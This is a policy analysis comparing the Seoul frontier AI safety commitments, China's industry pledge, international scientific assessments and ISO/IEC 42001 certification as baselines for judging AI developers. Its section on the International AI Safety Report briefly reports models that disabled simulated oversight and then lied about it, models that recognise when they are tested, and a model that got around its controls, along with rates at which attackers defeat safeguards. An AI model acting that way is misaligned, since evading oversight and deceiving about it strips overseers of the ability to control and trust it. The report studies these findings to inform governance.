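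The six commitments cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research on frontier safety. Singer concludes from the shared language that the Seoul commitments directly inspired them. He also sees a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one. In 2023, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British summit's declaration. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. Ten days after his article appeared, MiniMax and 01.AI were listed as signatories, but the larger companies did not join them.

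A second version came out at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, under a coalition of Chinese institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the changes. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing frontier risks, without specifying which ones, and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it dropped earlier references to AI agents and robots. A new seventh commitment promised international cooperation. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the original 17 signatories, but they are known mainly for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity.

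DeepSeek's position in this round is disputed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called it conspicuously absent. A reader commenting on the article objected that the new version was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge. Concordia AI describes five companies joining the original group and does not mention DeepSeek withdrawing. On either account, DeepSeek remains a signatory to the original December 2024 pledge.

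### Clause by clause

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before each release or update; no mention of outsiders |
| Transparency | A published framework and an account of its use; further detail for home governments | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks; no framework |
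| Security | Unreleased model weights, against hackers and insiders | Training data, user data, software and hardware; no mention of weights |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", without a definition |
| Duty to halt | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Open models | No mention | "Appropriate safety measures" |

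The two texts are most similar on red-teaming, though the Chinese one is clearer about when to test because it covers updates as well as new models. They differ in what testers look for, with the Chinese text prioritizing performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet it by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The July 2025 revision reduces this difference but does not remove it, because a company still decides which high-risk situations to examine.

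Both texts call for companies to tell the public about their models' capabilities and limitations. Only the Seoul commitments require a framework, which lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with a plan it wrote beforehand. Without a framework, a Chinese company can describe its safety measures after each release, but outsiders have no earlier plan to check them against.

On security, the Seoul commitments focus on the theft of dangerous models, while the Chinese pledge focuses on poisoned training data, leaked user information and attacks on servers. This may be partly because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" pledge naturally includes ordinary data protection. Theft also matters less to a company that plans to release its weights, though it still matters before release, when the company may not yet know what the model can do.

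The Chinese pledge improves on the Seoul commitments by at least recognising the subject of open models. The Seoul commitments were written mostly with closed models in mind, even though several signatories release weights. But the Chinese pledge's phrase "appropriate safety measures" lets developers choose the measures, just as the Seoul commitments let them set their own thresholds.

The Chinese pledge differs most from the Seoul commitments on thresholds and halting. A "risk baseline" could serve as a threshold if a company chose to define it that way, but the Chinese text sets no consequence for crossing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) likewise finds that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical thresholds. Singer suggests that the reason is economic, because Beijing wanted AI to support growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during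 the COVID years, did not want to seem restrictive. The omission therefore doesn't show that Chinese companies reject halting in principle, and three of them accepted it in Seoul.

### Who has published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around the end of 2025, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published such a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Zhang and colleagues also count these two as failures, for a total of eight out of 20.

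Just after the Paris deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Still, the deadline may have had some effect. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment with contributors from many countries, notes that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. Some of them might have written one without the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit.

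In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. This was still true of Z.ai in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute found that it had signed the commitments but not published a framework. Its later security reviews and staged release of GLM-5.3 are real safeguards, but they do not specify in advance what result would stop a release, which Z.ai had promised to explain. The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older. Both still had no framework on METR's list, and neither is among the Chinese companies whose recent improvements the previous section described.

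Z.ai has had a Chinese example to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework meant as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It sets early warning indicators and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. An accompanying technical report tested 18 models against them. A Chinese signatory could adopt this framework, adjust the thresholds and publish the result.

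The failure extends beyond China. Mistral, which operates under a far more demanding European law, has a record similar to Z.ai's. Signing also predicts little about a company's safeguards. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores on the AI Safety Index are almost identical. Mistral and xAI signed and both failed. Tencent and Moonshot never signed, but they took some of the clearest recent steps among Chinese companies.

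### Whether the Western signatories still comply

Publishing a framework satisfies only part of the commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. As described in the previous section, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened their promises to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do.

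This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which has no such condition. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company explicitly does not commit to following them on its own. If a model crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards could not reduce the risk, the Seoul commitments would require the company to stop, while its own policy would require it only to consider stopping.

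Anthropic has a possible defence in the preamble, which allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this lets a signatory revise even the promise to halt in paragraph IV. Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of every version, shows that the policy has reached version 3.4, the fourth revision since that change.

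That reading would leave little of the strongest clause in the text. On a better reading, companies may change how they identify risks or set thresholds, but may not abandon the result those methods are meant to achieve. The outcome the preamble protects is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and a company that proceeds despite a risk it has itself called intolerable is not managing that risk. No court or secretariat can settle which reading is right, but an assessor who uses the Seoul commitments should at least record that the four companies published frameworks and weakened the duty to halt, instead of giving them a single mark for compliance.

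Companies have followed other clauses unevenly as well. Signatories promised to "work toward information sharing". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had done so, but did not say which companies or what they had shared. Signatories are also expected to give their home governments details that they cannot publish. In its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety.

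Chinese developers have a firmer duty to report to government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. The rules do not target catastrophic incidents, however, so a company could comply without telling anyone that its model had tried to copy itself.

Outsiders have particular trouble checking the promises on security, because a company's defences against theft are mostly invisible to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, where anyone can look for a watermark, and worst on protecting model weights.

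### Follow-up in China

Compliance with the Chinese pledge is even harder to measure, because the pledge requires fewer documents. CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it did. By July it had published summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little insight into what individual companies do.

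Companies can keep their promise to test their models without publishing the results. But they also promised to inform the public of potential risks, and the low rate of published results described earlier is harder to reconcile with that promise, at least for powerful models with no safety disclosure.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agents in early February 2026. On 10 February, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its published results in 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new subjects. CAICT has also usually published its results without naming the companies, so customers can learn from them that a problem is common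 but not whether a particular company, such as DeepSeek, has solved it.

The October issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud business signed the pledge. The department fits the pledge's first commitment, to establish specialised safety teams, but its existence is little evidence of whether it can stop a release.

The state's involvement gives the Chinese pledge a possible route to enforcement that the Seoul commitments lack. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the safety pledge also became the basis for a law, its present text would require testing and safety teams but would not specify when a company must stop.

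### Seoul as the baseline

The best argument for measuring companies against the Seoul commitments is that the companies accepted them. If an assessor tells Z.ai to publish thresholds because Anthropic does, Z.ai can reply that it never agreed to follow Anthropic, but it did agree to the Seoul commitments. Under those commitments, thresholds should also take account of a company's own government and the international agreements that government has joined, so a Chinese signatory need not adopt American thresholds. The promise to halt is stronger than the current policies of several leading companies, so an assessor can use it to criticise Anthropic as well as Z.ai. An assessor who relied on leading practice could not do this when the leaders weaken their own policies.

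Compliance so far also counters the objection that only rich Western companies can meet such a standard. Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic have all published frameworks. Naver and G42 are outside the West, and neither has anything like OpenAI's position at the frontier. If they can write down their thresholds, Z.ai and MiniMax can too, and so could Alibaba if it chose to. Under the British approach, this would be good evidence that a published framework is reasonably practicable. Since 12 of 20 signatories have one, it is closer to ordinary practice than to the exceptional conduct of a few leaders.

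The Seoul commitments have serious weaknesses, however. Companies that set their own thresholds have an interest in setting them high. Experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. The commitments provide for neither, beyond noting that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Even that is often difficult because of the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks.

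Only three of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments are Chinese, and none of the three has been shown to have met the central requirement. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot did not sign, so the commitments are foreign to them in much the same way as Anthropic's policy is, even if the signatories are more varied.

The Chinese pledge covers three of those four. An assessor can ask any company that signed either text whether it has people responsible for safety, tests models before release, protects its systems and tells the public about the risks. Singer notes that most developers of powerful models have signed at least one of the two. These shared commitments are the closest thing to an industry baseline accepted in both countries, and they are worth using because a company that fails to meet them has not done what it pledged to do.

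China's pledge would not have stopped the release of any of the models that worry people most. Without breaking the pledge, a developer could have a safety team, run its tests, find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, describe this in the documentation and release the weights. Only the Seoul commitments would forbid that release, and only if the developer had set its threshold low enough. To judge whether a threshold is low enough, an assessor needs evidence about what models can do and how much harm would follow, from a source that both Chinese and Western developers have reason to trust.

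## The International AI Safety Report and other shared scientific assessments

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so an assessor needs outside evidence to judge whether those thresholds are low enough. The main candidate is the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, and the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published another assessment in November 2026.

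### Who makes the report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has final responsibility for the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria lead the writing team, which has more than 30 members. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

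Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member to an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback on the drafts, and the writers decide what to do with it. In the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the publishers call the edition "backed" by this panel. That backing is limited, because under the report's disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of Bengio.

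China nominated a member of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's summary (Bengio, 2026) lists 91 co-authors, including Yi Zeng, one of the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The United States is not on the panel. It supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

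American researchers took part even though their government did not, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text. China's government took part, but none of the 18 industry reviewers is a Chinese AI developer. An assessor can therefore tell OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, that it had a chance to correct the evidence.

### Catastrophic risks in the 2026 edition

The strongest evidence on biological weapons is about what models know. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Evidence that such knowledge helps people do dangerous work is more mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one recent trial in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small,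 may have had unrepresentative participants and used models that are now outdated.

Specialised biological AI tools are a further concern. Researchers have already used one to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Obtaining materials and doing laboratory work remain serious obstacles for an attacker, and experts disagree about how much AI reduces these obstacles. Better trials are hard to run because a realistic test of whether AI helps people make weapons could break the law or a treaty.

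Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that the necessary abilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

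These conclusions rest on evidence published before December 2025 and have aged quickly. In early 2026 the report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the autumn, METR's estimates for the best agents had passed 16 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because METR counts tasks that an agent completes half the time, but the increase is still large. In the summer's attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model also got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. Humans could still stop it, so this was not loss of control in the report's sense, but such behaviour now occurs outside laboratories.

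Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun publishing updates between editions for this reason. An assessor should therefore treat the report's account of what models can do as a minimum and check newer tests before accepting a developer's claim that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

### How well safeguards work

The second of these updates, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker with 30 attempts would get through about 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a safeguard that stops most single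 requests may not stop a persistent attacker.

Safeguards are improving, and developers report falling success rates for attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads. But a public contest still produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues describe several common weaknesses:

- Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works best against attacks the developer already knows about.
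- Filters on questions and answers are often effective, but some attacks defeat them.
- Attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge are often reversible.
- Human supervisors tend to trust a system too much, and cannot check decisions that happen too quickly.

For this reason the report favours defence-in-depth, in which several independent layers protect against the failure of any one of them. Independence is important because two filters that miss the same coded request provide little more protection than one.

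The report expresses less confidence in company policies than in individual techniques. Frontier safety frameworks are the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but there is little evidence on how well companies follow them or how much they reduce risk. There is no established procedure for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

### Why no company can breach it

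The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and staged release, and gives evidence for and against them, but it does not specify who should adopt them or when. A developer such as Z.ai therefore can neither comply with the report nor violate it. Readers sometimes mistake the report's findings for recommendations. IISD, a Canadian research institute, wrote that the report "recommends" layering several safeguards, although the report presents layering as a finding about what works.

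A scientific finding can still change what a developer has to explain. Suppose a Chinese company plans to release the weights of a model with strong biology skills. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests but has not removed dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing such material can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Given that finding, the company may have to explain why it did not filter its data.

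Under the British test of reasonable practicability, the company would have to show that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The financial cost alone is unlikely to meet that test. Filtering that added $2 million to a $200 million training run would raise its cost by 1%. A better argument is that filtering may make the model worse at legitimate medical research. Filters also make mistakes, and material in many languages is harder to sort. The company could address the loss of useful abilities by releasing the filtered model and offering a more capable version only to vetted laboratories.

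The company also could not easily claim that filtering is impractical in China, since Tencent has already limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training. It would have a stronger defence if it retrained the model as an attacker might and showed that the model still gave no meaningful help with a weapon. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. If the Chinese company had a similar result, filtering would remove little risk, and the company could justify leaving it out.

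The tenfold figure comes from a single study and measures resistance to retraining, so it does not mean that an attack becomes ten times less likely. Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. An assessor should therefore use the finding to demand an explanation from companies that leave their data unfiltered, but should not fail all of them. The developer of a closed model might have a good explanation, because it can screen answers and ban users after release.

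### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. An advisory body created by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the panel in 2024, and the General Assembly set its terms of reference in August 2025. At the India summit in February 2026, Guterres said the panel's purpose was to provide "facts we can trust—and share", Common Dreams reported. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

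Governments outside the Bletchley process have less reason to see the UN panel as other countries' project, because the General Assembly includes almost every country. The panel's preliminary report is also broader, covering AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. Bengio's team narrowed the second edition of its report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The narrower report is more useful for judging a developer's protection against bioweapons, but the UN panel is better placed to persuade governments that the risk concerns them.

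### The World Internet Conference assessment

Yi Zeng and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The writers all work at Chinese institutions, but the contributors include people from Britain, France, Germany and Brazil. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, Chinese companies missing from Bengio's list of reviewers, also contributed material or comments. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google contributed.

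The assessment measures how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. They include the United States and China, and 13 are high-income countries. Researchers answered yes-or-no questions about 130 facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They combined the answers into 22 indicators across six dimensions and rated each country on every indicator from S, the highest tier, down to D. A rating of S or A means a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The assessment includes no overall scores or rankings.

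| Dimension | Ratings of S or A | Weakest indicator (countries with S or A) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registers and audits of AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
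| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments have found it easier to create institutions than to check what developers do. Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but slightly more than 40% have them for independent verification and fewer than 40% for red-teaming and safety audits. Only six have them for reporting incidents and near misses, so a developer that discovers a dangerous failure in most of these countries may have no dependable system for reporting it.

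A country can earn an A for testing without requiring developers to test before release, if domestic institutions have published red-team results for particular models and evaluations of whole systems. One conscientious laboratory could therefore raise its country's rating even if its competitors tested nothing. Low ratings are uncertain because the researchers relied on public information and counted an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it.

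The ratings apply to countries, so they cannot show whether Z.ai or Anthropic has adequate safeguards, but they can help an assessor evaluate a company's defence. For example, if a developer claims that its government already checks for catastrophic risks, the assessor can look at how that country rates on testing and verification before accepting the claim.

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the World Internet Conference document makes recommendations. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. For open models, it suggests releasing in phases according to capability and the risk of misuse. MiniMax staff contributed to the document, and the company had already promised to publish thresholds when it joined the Seoul commitments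 in early 2025. The document states that it represents no institution's position, so it does not commit MiniMax to anything, but it makes thresholds harder to dismiss as a foreign idea.

### Acceptance and precision

Joint authorship makes it harder to reject the evidence on the basis of its source. A Chinese regulator who doubts a claim by Anthropic may take the same claim more seriously from a report with a Chinese panel member and advisers from Tsinghua. There are some signs of this in China. The World Internet Conference paper repeatedly cites Bengio's report, and China Daily covered Bengio's report respectfully, noting that it made no specific policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations probably made the report easier for governments to support. But accepting evidence commits a government to little, and China's support for the report has not yet produced a binding rule on frontier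 risks.

The two reports are also less independent of each other than they seem. Yi Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang and Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI contributed to both, and Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed Bengio's. The reports agree about cyberattacks, for example, partly because the later one draws on the earlier.

Because they are written for so many governments, these assessments are vague about how much risk is too much, though they report exact figures from individual studies. Bengio and colleagues write that acceptable risk thresholds may vary across regions. Every government can agree with that sentence, and any developer can cite it to defend a lenient threshold. The World Internet Conference paper likewise assesses urgency and severity without setting numerical limits, and it leaves out military uses of AI.

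Some of the caution reflects real disagreement among scientists. Bengio's writers had full discretion over their text, so governments could not simply negotiate awkward findings away. But the writers could not settle whether AI mainly makes trained attackers more efficient or gives beginners abilities they lacked. That question matters for the Seoul commitments. In the earlier example, one company set its threshold at substantial help to a trained biologist and the other at enabling a beginner. An assessor cannot tell from the report which company is right. The report does show that researchers take both dangers seriously, so the company that counts only beginners should explain why it leaves out help to trained biologists.

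## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of management processes

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to let an outside auditor check its records, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the scientific reports provide for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 as the first international management system standard for AI. It covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of safety for its products.

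### How the standard works

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) is designed for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. Its requirements follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can add AI to its existing audits and records.

The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and sets objectives. It then carries out a risk assessment, using its own criteria to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It also carries out an impact assessment, which examines the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies.

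The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, so a company may weigh commercial opportunities and injuries in the same assessment. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the definition in ISO and IEC's guide for safety standards, which covers only the probability and severity of harm to people.

Next, the company chooses its controls, the measures that limit each risk. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, summarises their subjects as policy, roles, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties.

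A company need not adopt all 38 controls, and it may add others. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", where it justifies every control it includes or leaves out. Google Cloud tells customers on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". But the statement must reflect every risk the company has identified and the measures it has taken against each.

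The company then checks its own work through internal audits, which its staff or a hired outsider can carry out. Senior managers review the results and correct any failure to meet the requirements.

### What an auditor inspects

Certification is voluntary. An accredited certification body examines the management system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for these bodies on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, audit length, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Some developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, obtained their first certificates before those rules existed.

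The auditor looks for evidence that the company follows its own management system, including written risk criteria, completed assessments, records of who approved what, and proof that the company corrected earlier failures. The auditor does not test whether the model will explain how to culture a pathogen. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page explains that the standard deals with AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

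Auditors also see only a sample of a company's work. When EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality management under ISO 9001, it warned on the certificate that, because of the limits of sampling, the certificate was not meant to give any assurance about Google's performance. ISO 9001 is a different standard, but audits of AI management build on the same general rules for certification bodies.

Company B from the earlier example could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model. Suppose B plans to publish the weights of a model with strong biology skills. Its staff identify a risk that the model could help someone make biological weapons, and decide that the risk is acceptable if the model refuses at least 95% of 500 dangerous requests. The model refuses 97%. An executive approves the release, and B publishes the weights. Within days, a stranger retrains a copy so that it no longer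 refuses anything.

B can show the auditor the criterion, the test result and the signed approval. The auditor would have found fault if B had skipped the test, or had released the model after a score of 90% without explanation. A good auditor might still object that the impact assessment ignored retraining, an obvious danger for an open-weight model. B could then add a page on retraining and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no capability threshold, so the auditor cannot cite a level of biological skill at which B must keep the weights private.

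The certificate would still be accurate. It would show that, during the period the auditor examined, B had a working process for managing risk and people responsible for it. A customer who read it as a statement about the model would be mistaken.

### Adoption in China and the United States

China takes part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee that wrote the standard. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), by a European standards expert posted to China, describes the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42's work and is run from the China Electronics Standardization Institute. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) held the secretariat of SC 42 when national bodies voted on the final draft in late 2023. American and Chinese standards bodies therefore both have a place in SC 42, while Anthropic's policy and the Chinese industry pledge have no such shared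 participation.

China has also made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard. *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) took effect on 28 November 2024 and is equivalent to the international text, with minimal editorial changes such as a shorter title. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Huawei, Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek helped draft it. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are not on the list of drafters.

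Several large developers hold certificates, but for different parts of their business:

- **Alibaba Cloud:** CQC (2024), the China Quality Certification Centre, issued its certificate on 28 August 2024. The announcement does not give the scope.
- **Anthropic:** Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system from Schellman, an American certification body. Anthropic lists it among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work.
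- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives a broad scope, covering its consumer and business products and its models.
- **Google:** The certificate covers Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app.
- **Microsoft:** Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Another, from Microsoft's Azure business, covers the Azure AI Foundry models and Security Copilot.
- **IBM:** Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report a certificate for the management system behind its open Granite models.

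DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax do not appear to have announced certificates, though they may hold them. A certificate's scope can also be narrow. DNV, a Norwegian certification body, certified the phone maker Honor for five applications that run on Honor's own operating system. An assessor should therefore ask whether a certificate covers the training and release of models or only a product built on them.

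The AI Safety Index suggests that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reveals little about catastrophic risk. Alibaba Cloud and Anthropic have both obtained one, but Anthropic received a C+ on risk assessment and Alibaba Cloud received an F. Alibaba may test more than it publishes, but its certificate did not require it to show outsiders any test for dangerous capabilities.

### The case for certification

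The standard's main advantage is its formal legitimacy. A Chinese developer can dismiss Anthropic's policy as a competitor's document, but it can hardly call ISO/IEC 42001 foreign when its own government has adopted it. European standards bodies have also adopted it, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

Auditors also already work across borders. The Swiss company SGS certified the Beijing robotics business OrionStar, and SGS's *Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2024) describes the certificate as the first of its kind in China. A foreign auditor therefore does not need a treaty between governments to examine how a Chinese company manages AI. Robotics is less sensitive than frontier models, but an agreement on frontier safeguards could use the same accreditation, contracts and confidentiality rules.

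A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to accept inspection, because customers can demand one when they buy AI services. It may also be more informative than a company's own account of its safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about datasheets, the documents that describe a dataset. A datasheet signals nothing if any other seller could write it just as easily. Having an auditor check its claims makes it signal a great deal, because a false claim would hurt the seller. The same reasoning applies to a developer's claim that it reviews every model before release.

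Governments can write standards into law. ISO (2023) told national bodies, on the cover of the final draft, to consider before voting that regulations might one day refer to the text. A regulator that referred to it would not have to invent a system of auditing, but would still need to add its own requirements, as European law does. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

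ISO/IEC 42001 requires a statement of applicability, which has to reflect all the risks a company has identified. An assessor could already ask Alibaba Cloud for its statement and check whether it covers biological weapons and loss of control. If these risks are missing, either the company has not recognised them or they fall outside the certificate's scope. Alibaba could refuse to share the document, but a large customer or a regulator would have more influence.

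### The case against it

The standard's breadth limits its value for frontier developers. KPMG (2025) announced that its international organisation had earned the same certificate. An accounting firm that uses AI faces very different dangers from a laboratory that trains the most capable models, so requirements that suit both will contain little about pathogens.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider the "intended purpose" of its AI systems. That is a reasonable starting point for a tool that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its worst uses are ones the developer never intended. Ziosi and colleagues count ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards made mainly for narrow AI, and they argue that developers must look beyond a system's intended use to foreseeable misuse.

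The committee could also hardly have built on frontier safety frameworks, because voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 began on 6 October 2023, only weeks after Anthropic published its first one.

Formal standards are slow to catch up. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for a standard that classifies AI methods and capabilities, moving its publication to April 2027. That delay is longer than the average seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones. If a committee set detailed biological thresholds at this pace, the tests behind them could be obsolete by the time the standard appeared. The committee could avoid this by putting the duty to test and halt in the standard and keeping the tests in a document that experts update more often.

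HSE might accept such a standard as good practice but expect more for hazards on this scale. For a frontier developer, certification is better used as a minimum for record-keeping and responsibility. A company needs written risk criteria to be well prepared for a catastrophe, but it may still set them far too low.

### Whether a frontier standard is coming

ISO and IEC do not appear to be drafting a standard devoted to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The closest project is a technical specification that would offer guidance on identifying, analysing and treating the risks of generative AI. A ballot to start it opened in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* entry. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Common test methods would make results from Beijing and San Francisco easier to compare, but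 someone would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

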